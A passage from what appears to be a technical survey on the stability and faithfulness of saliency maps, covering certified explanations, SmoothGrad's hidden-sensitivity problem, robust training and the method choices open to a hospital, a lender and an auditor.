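For ρ = 0.1, the lowest possible score of pixel 2 is 0.55 and the highest possible score of pixel 3 is 0.39. Pixels 1 and 2 are therefore certain to stay in the top two, although they might swap places. For ρ = 0.2, pixel 3 could overtake pixel 2 but not pixel 1, so the certificate guarantees only that at least one of the original two stays in the top two.

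In general, pixel i stays ahead of pixel j as long as

ρ < σ · (Φ⁻¹(pᵢ) − Φ⁻¹(pⱼ)) / 2

For pixels 2 and 3, the limit is 0.150. This assumes that the scores are exact. With a finite number of copies, one has to lower the estimate for pixel 2 and raise the one for pixel 3 to allow for sampling error. A standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality), applied to all five pixels at once with 95 per cent confidence, gives the following radii if the estimated scores are the same as before:

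| Noisy copies | Allowance for error in each score | Certified radius for the top two |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.163 | 0.039 |
| 1,000 | 0.051 | 0.113 |
| 10,000 | 0.016 | 0.138 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.150 |

Each copy takes one forward and one backward pass, so a useful certificate needs far more than the 10 to 50 passes of an ordinary SmoothGrad map. The number of copies needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of pixels, as in Agarwal and colleagues' bound for SmoothGrad. A 224-by-224 image, with 50,176 pixels, needs about 2.7 times as many copies as five pixels do for the same allowance.

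The radius is a bigger problem. If a 224-by-224 colour photograph had scores like those in the example, a radius of 0.15 would cover a change of about a tenth of a brightness level at every pixel value. On a CIFAR-10 image, it would cover about 0.7 levels. Covering a 2-level change on the photograph would require a σ of about 5, five times the full range of pixel values. Even if the top pixels had scores of 0.99 and all the others 0.01, it would require a σ of 1.3. The shifted edge described earlier, at a distance of 8.7, is even further outside any such certificate.

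The guarantee also applies only to the map for one fixed class. If a perturbation changes the prediction and the software then explains the new class, the guarantee doesn't cover the new map.

### Certifying single pixels

*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) also makes the maps sparse before smoothing them, but treats the result as a segmentation problem, labeling each pixel as important or unimportant. The certificate applies to each pixel's label instead of its rank relative to other pixels.

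The example shows the difference. If a pixel counts as important when its score exceeds ½, its certified radius is σ · Φ⁻¹(p), where p is the probability of whichever category wins. With exact scores, this gives the following:

| Pixel | Category | Probability of that category | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Important | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| 2 | Important | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| 3 | Unimportant | 0.75 | 0.17 |
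| 4 | Unimportant | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| 5 | Unimportant | 0.95 | 0.41 |

For perturbations up to 0.14, the certificate covers every pixel except the second, so a viewer could display that pixel as undecided. The ranking certificate guarantees both top pixels up to 0.15 but does not show which individual categories are secure. A map with undecided areas may be more useful to a doctor than a single overlap figure for the whole picture.

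The method uses only the finished maps, so it works with any black-box attribution method, but it must compute a whole map for each noisy copy. With Integrated Gradients and 50 points per map, 1,000 noisy copies would take 50,000 gradient computations. Making the maps sparse also removes any distinction between a pixel that barely reaches the threshold and one that dominates the map.

### Certifying the direction of the map

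*Certified ℓ₂ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) uses uniform noise and keeps the graded scores. It gives a lower bound on the cosine similarity between the smoothed map of an image and that of any perturbed copy within a given Euclidean distance of it.

A simplified version of the argument shows how this is possible. Draw the noise uniformly from a ball of radius R, and scale every noisy map to length one before averaging. If the image moves by ρ, the old and new balls still overlap. Let q be the share of their volume that they have in common. The samples in the shared region contribute equally to both averages, so the averages can differ by at most 2(1 − q). If the original average has length m, and m is greater than this difference, then

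cosine similarity ≥ √(1 − (2(1 − q)/m)²)

With q = 0.9 and m = 0.5, the similarity is at least 0.92. With q = 0.7, the possible difference is 0.6, which is more than the map's length of 0.5, so the bound gives no guarantee. The length m is close to 1 if the noisy maps agree and close to 0 if they point in many different directions, so inconsistent maps are hard to certify even after averaging.

Sampling affects this certificate less than the radius does. The average of N unit-length maps typically lies within 1/√N of its limit, whatever the number of pixels, so 1,000 maps give an error of about 0.03. But in a space with many dimensions, two balls overlap substantially only if their centres are very close. For a 224-by-224 colour image and a ball of radius 39, which gives about the same noise per pixel value as SmoothGrad at 10 per cent, q = 0.9 corresponds to ρ = 0.025. A change of that size,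 spread evenly over the image, alters each pixel value by less than a fiftieth of a brightness level. A sharper proof could improve the figure, but it couldn't increase the overlap between the balls.

The guarantee also depends on the shape of the sampling region. Wang and colleagues' Uniform Gradient draws each pixel value independently, so its samples fill a box instead of a ball. With their ImageNet radius of 51 levels, shifting every value by one level leaves the original and shifted boxes overlapping by a fraction of (1 − 1/102)^150,528, which is practically zero. The overlap argument therefore can't certify Uniform Gradient against such a change, although the measured maps were fairly robust.

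### Certifying that the explanation supports the prediction

Some methods with similar names certify the network's prediction given the explanation, rather than the explanation itself. They treat the explanation as a selected set of features and show the network only those features. The explanation is stable if the network makes the same prediction when shown a few more features. This guarantee doesn't rule out a completely different map for a nearby image.

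*Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (2023) makes such a guarantee possible by averaging the network's predictions over random masks. Each mask keeps every visible feature with probability λ and hides it otherwise. Revealing r more features can affect a masked input only if the mask keeps at least one of them, which has a probability of at most rλ. Each class's average probability can therefore change by at most rλ, and the prediction is safe as long as

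r < (lead of the top class over the runner-up) / (2λ)

Suppose the features are image patches, λ is ⅛, and the network gives the top class 0.80 and the next 0.20 when it sees only the selected patches. The limit is 0.60/0.25 = 2.4, so revealing any two more patches can't change the prediction. A smaller λ extends the guarantee, but the network sees fewer patches at a time and may become less accurate. The guarantee applies only to the averaged network, which would have to replace the original.

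A probabilistic alternative from 2025 estimates how likely the prediction is to stay the same when someone reveals a random set of extra features. It works on the original network without smoothing, but it doesn't guarantee that the prediction will survive every possible addition. By Hoeffding's inequality, 738 random sets are enough to estimate the probability to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence. But with 100 hidden patches, there are 4,950 ways to reveal two, so even a survival probability of 95 per cent would mean that about 250 pairs change the prediction.

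## Whether a smoothed map still describes the deployed network

A certificate can guarantee that a smoothed map is stable, but not that it accurately describes the deployed network. A SmoothGrad map is the gradient of a network whose output is averaged over noisy inputs, and a β-smoothed map comes from a copy of the network with softplus in place of ReLU, but people act on the original network's predictions. Deploying the smoothed network removes this mismatch, but it replaces the network that people wanted to understand.

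### The hidden-sensitivity objection

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, warned that smoothing away the gradients of background pixels may hide the fact that the network is quite sensitive to those pixels. The argument has four steps:

1. The smoothed map describes a smoother function than the deployed network.
2. Users and attackers deal with the deployed network.
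3. The deployed network can react strongly to a feature that the smoother function almost ignores.
4. The map can therefore give a low score to a feature that could change the prediction.

The two functions can indeed differ this much. Take a score with two inputs, each between 0 and 1:

S(x) = x₁ + 0.1 · sin(50x₂)

The second input adds a fine ripple. At x₂ = 0, the gradient map is (1, 5). Blurring multiplies the ripple's slope by exp(−50²σ²/2), which is about 0.000004 for σ = 0.1, so the SmoothGrad map is (1, 0.00002). According to this map, x₂ has practically no influence, but raising x₂ by 8 levels out of 255 raises the score by 0.1, three times as much as the same change to x₁.

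These effects can add up across an image's many pixels. If 1,000 background pixels each contributed such a ripple, changing them all by 8 levels could raise the score by 100, while x₁ can never raise it by more than 1. Many attacks on predictions exploit this kind of weakness. The fast gradient sign method, for example, uses the raw gradient to find which direction raises the loss for each pixel, then moves every pixel by the same amount in its direction.

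Ross and Doshi-Velez suggested that SmoothGrad might hide a network's sensitivity, but they did not measure how often this happens. They suspected that the need for smoothing pointed to a problem with the networks themselves, and their experiments instead tested training networks to have smoother gradients.

A SmoothGrad user can recover some of the information that averaging hides, with almost no extra computation. For each pixel, the average squared derivative over the noisy copies equals the square of the average derivative plus the variance. SmoothGrad keeps the average and discards the variance, which VarGrad displays. In the ripple example, the derivative for x₂ has an average near 0 but a standard deviation of about 3.5, while the derivative for x₁ is always 1. Showing both maps would reveal that the network responds to x₂, even though the positive and negative derivatives nearly cancel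 in the average.

### The reply: a point gradient describes too small a region

Defenders of smoothing can answer that the plain gradient is accurate only over a region too small to matter, and that an average better predicts the effect of realistic changes. The ripple example supports them too, once the change to x₂ is large:

| Change | Actual change in the score | Predicted by the gradient map | Predicted by SmoothGrad |
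|---|---|---|---|
| Raise x₁ by 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| Raise x₂ by 0.031 | 0.100 | 0.157 | 0.000 |
| Raise x₂ by 0.5 | −0.013 | 2.5 | 0.000 |

Yeh and colleagues give an example in which the gradient map misses a feature that the averaged map captures. Their function has two inputs, a and b. When a > b, it depends only on a if the whole-number part of a − b is even, and only on b if it is odd. At (20, 11.9) the difference is 8.1, so the gradient is (1, 0) and b appears irrelevant. But raising b by 4 raises the function from 16 to 18. With noise wide enough to cover many of these switches between a and b, SmoothGrad gives about (0.5, 0.5) and correctly predicts a rise of 2. If b rises by only 0.05, the function doesn't change, so the gradient map is the correct one.

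They also proved that if the network's own responses are steady, a fragile map must make large errors somewhere, so instability can be evidence of unfaithfulness. Suppose that erasing the same patch from two neighbouring images lowers their class scores by amounts that differ by at most 1. If the map predicts a drop of 2 for one image and 8 for the other, the two errors must add up to at least 5, so at least one is 2.5 or more.

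The disagreement is about which changes to an image the map should cover. An average over random noise describes the network's typical response over a region about as wide as the noise. That may suit a doctor who wants to know which tissue mattered, but it is wrong for someone checking whether the network is safe to expose to manipulated images, because attackers choose atypical changes.

### What infidelity shows as smoothing increases

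Yeh and colleagues tested the reply by measuring infidelity, the squared error of a map's predicted changes in the class score. They averaged 200 gradient maps over uniform noise with a radius of 0.2. For the lowest infidelity in each test, they also computed a map designed to minimise it:

| Data and map | Maximum sensitivity, plain | Maximum sensitivity, smoothed | Infidelity, plain | Infidelity, smoothed | Infidelity, optimised map |
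|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, gradient | 0.86 | 0.23 | 4.12 | 1.84 | 0.51 |
| MNIST, Gradient × Input | 0.56 | 0.28 | 2.38 | 1.89 | 0.46 |
| CIFAR-10, Gradient × Input | 1.15 | 1.15 | 15.99 | 13.94 | 2.27 |
| ImageNet, Gradient × Input | 1.16 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

Smoothing more than halved the infidelity of the gradient map on MNIST but made almost no difference on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 it reduced infidelity by 13 per cent without improving stability. The optimised map had an advantage because the test used the same perturbations that defined it, but the remaining gap between it and SmoothGrad shows how much of the network's response to those perturbations SmoothGrad misses.

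In another experiment on MNIST, Yeh and colleagues increased the smoothing radius from 0.1 to 2.0. Infidelity fell and then gradually rose, while sensitivity kept falling. Past a certain point, more smoothing made the map steadier but less accurate, and a user who looked only at stability would have kept increasing the radius. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 2 is twice the full range, so many of the averaged gradients came from inputs that looked nothing like the original digit.

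A theorem in the same paper helps explain the turning point. It limits the infidelity of the smoothed map to

C₂ / (1 − 2√C₁)

times the average infidelity of the maps it combines. C₁ is small if the network responds similarly at the different noisy copies, relative to the maps' errors. C₂ is small if the errors at those copies have opposite signs and cancel. With C₁ = 0.04, for example, smoothing is certain to help only if C₂ is below 0.6. A wider radius brings in copies at which the network responds differently, which tends to raise C₁ and weaken the guarantee. The theorem's stated condition allows C₁ up to about 0.71, but its proof works only below 0.25, where the denominator is positive.

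These results support the reply for large changes. They do not refute the hidden-sensitivity objection, because the test of the MNIST gradient maps replaced the whole digit with a noisy black image, and the test of the other maps erased square patches. A network could be extremely sensitive to changes of 2 levels with little effect on either test.

### When two different networks get more similar maps

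Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, tested whether smoothing makes it harder to tell networks apart. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one trained to resist adversarial changes. For each of 1,735 ImageNet images, they computed the SmoothGrad map of the ordinary network and the plain gradient map of the robust one, then measured the structural similarity between the two maps.

Before smoothing, the saliency maps of two very different ResNet classifiers had an average similarity of 0.239. This grew by a factor of up to about 1.4 as the number of SmoothGrad samples rose to 800. Similarity increased just as steadily under two other measures and for a pair of GoogLeNet networks. Guided backpropagation also raised the ResNet similarity, to 0.377. Bansal and colleagues conclude that these methods can mislead people, because they make the maps of very different classifiers more alike.

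But the experiment doesn't prove that the smoothed map is false. Adding samples at a fixed noise level only reduces the sampling error, which makes the map correlate better with any related picture. If the noise in a single map has ten times the variance of the underlying average, going from 50 to 800 samples raises the correlation with a fixed map by about 9 per cent for this reason alone.

Both networks also recognise the same object, so some similarity between their maps may be genuine. A useful control would be the robust network's map for another image of the same class. If that map's similarity to the SmoothGrad map rose just as much, the increase would reflect the maps' general tidiness rather than a false resemblance between the networks. Even at 1.4 times the original similarity, the score would be only about 0.33, compared with 1 for identical maps.

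Because of this result, a smoothed map is still weak evidence about how a network was trained. Someone who saw a clean outline of a goblet could conclude that the network was robust, when the outline came partly from averaging. Comparing the ordinary network's plain gradient map with the smoothed one would show the effect of the averaging.

### A retrained network explains only its own decisions

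If a hospital deploys a network with lower curvature, the gradient map is exact for that network, so the hidden-sensitivity objection doesn't apply. The map can still poorly predict the effect of large changes to the input.

A saliency map of the retrained network can't explain decisions that the old network has already made. Suppose the old network labelled a tissue sample benign last year and the patient now wants to know why. The retrained network's map shows which parts of the image affect its own output, not the old network's, even if both networks give the sample the same label.

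The ordinary and robust networks may also disagree on the label. On ImageNet's validation images, the ordinary ResNet-50 in Bansal and colleagues' study was 75.59 per cent accurate and the robust one 56.25 per cent. On at least 19 per cent of the validation images, therefore, the ordinary network must have been right and the robust one wrong. For those images, a map of the robust network's predicted class would explain a different decision from the ordinary network's. Milder training methods reduce accuracy much less, but two equally accurate networks may still use different evidence.

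### Robust gradients and the nearest decision boundary

For a linear classifier with two classes, the gradient is perpendicular to the decision boundary, so moving along it is the shortest way to change the prediction. This can fail in a ReLU network, which is linear only within a small region around the image. The gradient is perpendicular to the boundary that would exist if that linear piece continued indefinitely, but the nearest real boundary may lie in another region and have a different orientation.

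Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, argue that robust networks largely avoid this problem. If the gradient map h changes by at most λ per unit of distance, x′ is the nearest point on the boundary and n is the boundary's perpendicular there, then

‖n − h(x)‖ ≤ λ‖x − x′‖

The proof treats n as the gradient map at x′, so the bound shows only that a slowly changing gradient can't change much on the way to the boundary. With more than two classes, that gradient doesn't necessarily point straight at the boundary. Suppose two classes have the raw scores x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. The boundary between them is the line x₂ = 0, which is perpendicular to (0, 1), but the gradient of the first score is (1, 1), which is 45 degrees away. The gradient of the difference between the two scores would be the right one to use.

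To test the prediction, they searched for the nearest boundary point of 1,500 correctly classified ImageNet images by combining several attacks. They then measured the Euclidean distance between the gradient map at the image and at that point. They did the same for Integrated Gradients with a black baseline and a version that starts from the boundary point instead:

| Training of the ResNet-50 | Gradient maps | Integrated Gradients maps |
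|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.48 | 17.07 |
| Adversarial, Euclidean distance up to 3 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Adversarial, up to 4 levels per pixel | 2.25 | 1.74 |
| Adversarial, up to 8 levels per pixel | 1.61 | 1.45 |

The difference is large, and it is more impressive because a robust network's boundary usually lies further from the image. However, some of the difference may reflect the shorter gradients that adversarial training produces, and cosine distance would ignore their length.

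Wang, Fredrikson and Datta give a theorem for one-layer networks which suggests that, as σ grows, SmoothGrad maps align better with the nearest decision boundary of the blurred network. A SmoothGrad map can therefore point accurately towards a boundary that is not the deployed network's. Their boundary version of Integrated Gradients avoids this by using the original network throughout, but finding the exact nearest boundary is computationally infeasible for large networks, so the result depends on how well the search approximates it.

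### Which features change with robust training

A common explanation for the clearer maps of robust networks is that these networks use different features. Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that ordinary networks rely partly on patterns that predict the label but that an imperceptible change can reverse. Robust training discourages a network from using these patterns, so it relies on features that are more visible to people.

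Ross and Doshi-Velez found evidence that fits this account. They trained networks with and without a penalty on the squared length of the loss gradient, using three datasets of small images showing digits, house numbers and letters. They then generated images to fool each network and tested them on the others. Images made to fool ordinary networks often failed against the penalised ones, but images made to fool a penalised network fooled every network about equally well.

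A simple interpretation is that the penalised networks had stopped using some features that the others still relied on, and kept only features that all the networks used. In one test, an attack tried to turn zeros and ones into every other digit by changing only the most influential pixels. For the penalised network, many of the altered images strongly resembled the target digit, so fooling it apparently required changes to strokes that people would recognise. In a small experiment, 11 participants also rated its mistakes as more reasonable.

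The location of a map's scores is weaker evidence. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta measured the share of the scores that fell inside a box drawn around the object:

| Map | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Integrated Gradients from the boundary | 0.54 | 0.74 |

Adversarial training raised the share of the gradient map inside the boxes from 0.47 to 0.60, but SmoothGrad raised it to 0.55 without changing the network. More than half of the improvement from adversarial training could therefore come from removing speckle, rather than from the network relying less on the background. The boxes are also an unreliable ground truth, because they can include background or miss relevant objects, and a network may rely on the background.

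None of these experiments shows which features a particular retrained network has dropped. To find out, one could erase the same regions from the same images and compare how the old and new networks' scores change. If erasing a region changes only the old network's score, the new network no longer uses that region.

### What theory says about the trade-off

In *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, Tan and Tian (2023) prove that the robustness of an explanation depends on the robustness of the network. A robust network therefore has robust explanations without further changes. They show that using a kernel to average a non-robust network over nearby inputs gives more robust explanations, but argue that this can make the explanations less faithful.

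"Robust" has to mean more than stable predictions, at least for gradient maps, because the two-unit network's map changed while its score stayed the same. A network with steady gradients already has steady maps, so smoothing changes them little. On an adversarially trained MNIST network, Yeh and colleagues found that SmoothGrad lowered infidelity only from 0.36 to 0.35, compared with a fall from 2.42 to 1.88 on an ordinary network. Bansal and colleagues found that the number of samples hardly affected the SmoothGrad maps of robust networks.

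Tan and Tian describe a trade-off between stability and faithfulness, while Yeh and colleagues conclude that stability and infidelity can improve together. These positions are compatible because the two groups measure faithfulness differently. According to Tadesse and colleagues, Tan and Tian's measure amounts to matching the gradient when the perturbations are Gaussian and the distance is Euclidean, whereas Yeh and colleagues tested predictions of larger changes.

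The noise level of SmoothGrad isn't a reliable way to control the trade-off, either. Tadesse and colleagues tested simple functions of three inputs, measuring faithfulness by the distance from the gradient and robustness by the differences between the maps of all pairs of inputs. The formula for the blurred score explains what they found. For one input:

| Function | Slope | Slope after blurring | Effect of more noise |
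|---|---|---|---|
| x³ | 3x² | 3x² + 3σ² | Less faithful, equally robust |
| eˣ | eˣ | eˣ · exp(σ²/2) | Less faithful, less robust |
| sin x | cos x | cos x · exp(−σ²/2) | Less faithful, more robust |

For the cubic function, noise adds the same amount to every map, so the differences between maps don't change. For the exponential, σ = 1 makes every score, and therefore every difference between maps, 65 per cent larger. Rescaling the maps before comparing them would remove this apparent loss of robustness. Only the sine shows the expected trade-off between faithfulness and robustness. These functions have no kinks, so they don't have the problem that SmoothGrad corrects in ReLU networks.

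Tadesse and colleagues instead choose the scores that minimise a weighted sum of unfaithfulness and instability. Suppose two neighbouring inputs have gradients 0 and 1, and we minimise the squared distance of each score from its gradient, plus r times the squared difference between the scores. The first score is then r/(1 + 2r), and the second is 1 minus that. With r = 0, the scores equal the gradients. With r = 1, they are ⅓ and ⅔, and as r grows, both approach ½. The weight makes the trade-off between faithfulness and stability explicit, but the method is slow for some combinations of properties.

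A map can be perfectly faithful and perfectly robust only if the gradient is constant, which means the function is linear. Even then, the map may lack other properties people want, such as equal scores for neighbouring pixels. The linear five-pixel network used earlier has the exact map (5, 4, 1, 0, 0), so evening out those scores would make the map less faithful. Knowing what the map will be used for does not always settle which property matters more. Tadesse and colleagues cite one user study in which smoothness mattered more than faithfulness for detecting a model's biases, and another in which faithfulness was essential for the same task.

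*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* analyses the problem in terms of frequency, where a high frequency means that the score changes sharply over a short distance. ReLU networks have sharp transitions and sometimes rely on individual pixels, so their gradient maps contain a lot of high-frequency detail. A smoother stand-in for the network removes this detail from the map, and the paper defines and measures the resulting "explanation gap" for several methods. In the ripple example, the gap arises because Gaussian blurring multiplies a ripple of frequency k by exp(−k²σ²/2). With σ = 0.1, blurring preserves 88 per cent of a ripple with k = 5 but almost nothing of one with k = 50. The paper also regularises the network to reduce its high-frequency content, so an explanation loses less detail.

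### Testing the map against the deployed network

To check a map, alter its highest-ranked features and compare the deployed network's response with the map's prediction. The infidelity formula from the section on measurement supplies the prediction, I·h(x), where I is the change subtracted from the image. Checking the top features alone would miss hidden sensitivity, so the procedure also includes low-ranked ones:

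1. Choose the sizes of change before looking at any results. For example, use 2 levels per pixel, 8 levels per pixel and the complete removal of small patches.
2. For each of a few hundred images, select the top 1 per cent of pixels in the map, an equal number from the bottom and an equal number at random.
3. For the small changes, shift each group of pixels twice, once in random directions and once in the directions that lower the score according to the deployed network's raw gradient. For the large change, replace patches centred on the selected pixels.
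4. Run the deployed network on every altered image and record the actual drop in the raw score of the original class. Don't use the softplus copy or an average over noisy inputs here.
5. Plot the actual drop against I·h(x), using the same scale factor for all images. Keep the results for each size and each group separate.

If removing the patches around the map's top pixels affects the output no more than removing random patches, the map is a poor guide to what the network uses. If the output changes a lot when the bottom pixels are shifted slightly along the raw gradient, the network is sensitive to them in a way the map doesn't show. In the ripple example, x₁ would pass at every size of change, and only the small change to x₂ would reveal the problem. Removing patches can produce images unlike those the network was trained on, so it helps to repeat the removal test with blurred patches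 as well as grey ones.

A retrained network needs the same check on its own responses. If people also want to use its maps to explain the old network's decisions, they should run the altered images through the old network too. A map that predicts only the new network's responses can't explain those decisions.

Results for individual images matter as well as averages, because Bansal and colleagues found that a small change in a method's settings could substantially alter the explanation of a single image while barely changing the average accuracy over the dataset.

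## Choosing a method, and combining the two

The people who need a method that produces stable and faithful maps may still be unable to use it, because some kinds of smoothing require control over training and others require many computations per map. The choice of method also determines which network the map explains.

### Four methods compared

In this table, a pass means one forward and one backward computation on a single input.

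| Method | Access needed | Cost per map | One-time cost | Effect on predictions | Network the map describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, such as SmoothGrad | Gradients of the deployed network | Usually 10 to 50 passes | Choosing σ and N | None | A blurred version of the deployed network |
| β-smoothing | Structure and weights of the deployed network | 1 pass | Making the softplus copy and choosing β | None | The softplus copy |
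| Curvature-penalty training | Training data and control of training | 1 pass | About 3 to 5 times ordinary training | Little loss of accuracy at moderate strength on CIFAR-10 | The deployed network, which is a new one |
| Adversarial training | Training data and control of training | 1 pass | Ordinary training plus one pass per attack step for every image in every epoch | Harder to fool, but often less accurate | The deployed network, which is a new one |

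The lower estimate for curvature penalties, a threefold increase in training computation, comes from counting passes. Dombrowski and colleagues need two backward passes to estimate the Hessian norm, in addition to the usual training pass. Threefold is probably too low, because the program must also differentiate that estimate with respect to the weights. Srinivas and colleagues measured a fivefold increase for CURE. Softplus and weight decay also lower curvature, and they add almost no computation to training.

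Adversarial training is easier to justify if the predictions also need protection. In Bhusal and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, it raised accuracy under attack from 4.8 to 54.3 per cent but lowered accuracy on unattacked images by about 10 points.

### When training costs less than averaging

Training has a fixed cost, while SmoothGrad adds a cost to every map, so training becomes cheaper after enough maps. The following is arithmetic on assumed figures, not a measurement. Training on 50,000 images for 100 epochs takes 5 million passes. A curvature penalty that triples this adds 10 million. SmoothGrad with N = 50 adds 49 passes per map, so the two costs are equal after

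10,000,000 / 49 ≈ 204,000 maps

Adversarial training with 30 attack steps adds 150 million passes, which moves the break-even point to about 3.1 million maps. Other assumptions change the result just as much:

| Assumption | Extra passes for training | Extra passes per map | Break-even (maps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training cost triples, N = 50 | 10 million | 49 | 204,000 |
| Same, but N = 10 | 10 million | 9 | 1.1 million |
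| Same as the first row, but an ordinary network already exists | 15 million | 49 | 306,000 |
| Same as the first row, but it takes ten runs to find a good penalty strength | 145 million | 49 | 3.0 million |
| 30-step adversarial training, N = 50 | 150 million | 49 | 3.1 million |
| Training cost triples, Integrated Gradients with 50 points, N = 50 | 10 million | 2,450 | 4,100 |
| Training cost triples, compared with β-smoothing | 10 million | 0 | Never |

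The compute needed to find a good penalty strength is easy to overlook. Dombrowski and colleagues trained 145 configurations for their study. A practitioner would need far fewer, but even ten runs with a curvature penalty take about as much compute as one run of 30-step adversarial training.

On hardware that computes 500 passes per second, the 10 million extra training passes take about five and a half hours, and the 49 extra passes for one SmoothGrad map take about a tenth of a second. Computing time is therefore unlikely to settle the choice for small images. It matters more for large networks, or when each map needs a certificate. *Certified ℓ₂ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* uses 100,000 samples for each bound by default. At one pass per sample, certifying 100 maps would take as many passes as the extra training, although the training wouldn't provide a certificate.

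### A hospital with a bought model

If the hospital with the pathology images has bought its network and can't retrain it, it can't use curvature penalties or adversarial training.

The remaining choice depends on how much of the network the vendor reveals. If the software returns gradients but hides the network's structure, the hospital can use SmoothGrad but not β-smoothing. If the vendor supplies the weights and structure, the hospital can use either. If the software returns only class scores, the hospital could use C-LIME, which converges to the same explanation as SmoothGrad as the number of samples grows. However, C-LIME's least-squares fit for a 224-by-224 colour image has 150,528 unknown coefficients and needs at least as many queries, unless the hospital groups the pixels into larger regions.

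Computation is a minor issue for the hospital. For 200 images a day, SmoothGrad with N = 50 needs 10,000 passes, which take 20 seconds at the assumed speed. At that rate, the hospital would take almost three years to reach 204,000 maps. It can therefore choose between SmoothGrad and β-smoothing by testing both against the deployed network on its own images, as described in the previous section. Scanner noise is probably a more common problem there than deliberate attacks, so the stability test should use noise from the hospital's own equipment.

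The answer would change if the vendor offered a retrained network with lower curvature. The maps might then need no averaging, but the hospital would have to validate the new network's predictions before using it on patients. The answer would also change if people had a reason to submit manipulated images, for example to support a false insurance claim. SmoothGrad and β-smoothing protect only weakly against attacks that target the smoothed map directly.

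### A lender training its own model

A lender that trains its own credit model can use any of the four methods. Its control of the network before deployment decides the choice, because it can give customers the exact map of the network that scored them. Attacks are also a concern, because a user can manipulate the input to create the impression that a decision relied on unacceptable features, as Dombrowski and colleagues point out. An applicant who altered a few entries this way could then contest a refusal as discriminatory.

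SmoothGrad is also awkward to use on credit data. Adding Gaussian noise to a photograph only makes it grainier, but adding it to a credit application can give the applicant 2.3 existing loans, or a value of 0.8 for home ownership when the only options are 1 for yes and 0 for no. The average would partly describe applicants who can't exist. Smoothing the network avoids this problem because the map uses only the real application.

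But evidence from images may not carry over to tables. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, compared several defences on three tabular datasets: Adult (predicting income from census data), Bank (predicting whether a customer will accept an offer) and COMPAS (predicting reoffending). They argue that people mainly look at the top few features, so a defence should preserve those rather than minimise the overall change in the map.

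Besides lowering curvature, training can widen the gap between the scores of important and unimportant features. Let hᵢ and hⱼ be the scores of an important and an unimportant feature. To first order, a change of length ε in the input can shrink the gap hᵢ − hⱼ by at most ε‖∇hᵢ − ∇hⱼ‖. If that product is 0.1, an attacker may be able to reverse a gap of 0.02 but not one of 0.30. Lowering the curvature reduces the product, and widening the gap makes the order of the two features harder to reverse for a given product.

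Chen and colleagues call their method R2ET. It adds a reward for wide gaps and a penalty on the Hessian norm to the training loss. They tested it with an attack that tries to push the top features down the ranking. The values below are the percentage of the eight highest-ranked features that stayed in the top eight:

| Network | Adult | Bank | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ReLU network | 87.6 | 83.0 | 84.2 |
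| Weight decay | 91.7 | 82.4 | 87.7 |
| Softplus in place of ReLU | 97.4 | 95.4 | 99.5 |
| Estimated Hessian penalty | 87.1 | 78.4 | 82.6 |
| SSR | 91.2 | 76.3 | 82.1 |
| Single-step adversarial training | 68.4 | 80.0 | 84.2 |
| R2ET | 92.1 | 80.4 | 92.0 |
| R2ET without the Hessian penalty | 97.5 | 100.0 | 91.0 |

In these tables, the estimated Hessian penalty was slightly worse than no defence, although it raised the corresponding figure for the top 50 pixels from 59.0 to 85.2 on MNIST and from 66.5 to 77.1 on CIFAR-10. Softplus, the simplest change, came first or second on two of the three datasets and was close behind on the third. A lender could reasonably try it first because it adds almost no computation.

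The result for adversarial training is less informative. Chen and colleagues used a single attack step to save time, and they attribute the poor results to that shortcut being unstable. Training with 30 or 40 steps might do better. The percentages also look more impressive than they are, because tabular data has few features. With 20 features, a randomly chosen top eight would overlap the original top eight by 40 per cent on average.

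A lender that repeats this comparison needs to choose an attack that suits the explanations it gives, because the result depends on the attack. When Chen and colleagues attacked the mean squared error between the maps, the adversarially trained network kept 91.4 per cent of its top features on Adult, compared with 68.4 per cent when they attacked the ranking. If the lender gives refused applicants a short list of reasons, the ranking attack is the relevant one.

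A network can widen the gaps by relying more heavily on its top features, which would change its decisions as well as its maps. The stability scores don't measure changes in decisions, so the lender should compare the old and new networks' decisions for each group of applicants, as well as their overall accuracy.

None of the four methods applies to models without a useful gradient, such as decision trees. If the lender already has a network that a regulator has approved, replacing it could take far more work than computing smoothed maps, and the lender would be in much the same position as the hospital.

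### An auditor explaining past decisions

An auditor who investigates last year's loan refusals has to explain the network that made them, so the auditor can't substitute a retrained network, even one that refuses the same applicants. The auditor needs the archived weights, the exact inputs and a record of which version of the network was in use on each date.

With those, the auditor can compute the plain gradient map at the original input. If small changes to the input rearrange that map, a smoothed map can be shown beside it to describe the network's broader behaviour. A SmoothGrad map should be reported with its σ, its N and the seed of the random noise, so that others can reproduce it exactly. A β-smoothed map involves no random numbers, but should be reported with its β. In both cases, the auditor should check the map's predictions on the archived network.

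Some questions are better answered without a map. If an applicant asks whether marital status affected a refusal, the auditor can change that entry and run the archived network again. This takes one forward pass per alternative and doesn't depend on any choice of smoothing. Other entries might still reveal marital status indirectly, so finding no effect wouldn't rule out discrimination, but a map of direct influences has the same limitation.

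If the lender no longer has the old weights, the auditor can't recover the map by training a similar network, and only the recorded inputs and outputs remain as evidence. If the lender had deployed a low-curvature network from the start, the plain gradient map might be steady enough by itself. Retraining can therefore help only with audits of decisions made after the new network goes into use.

### Averaging the maps of a robust network

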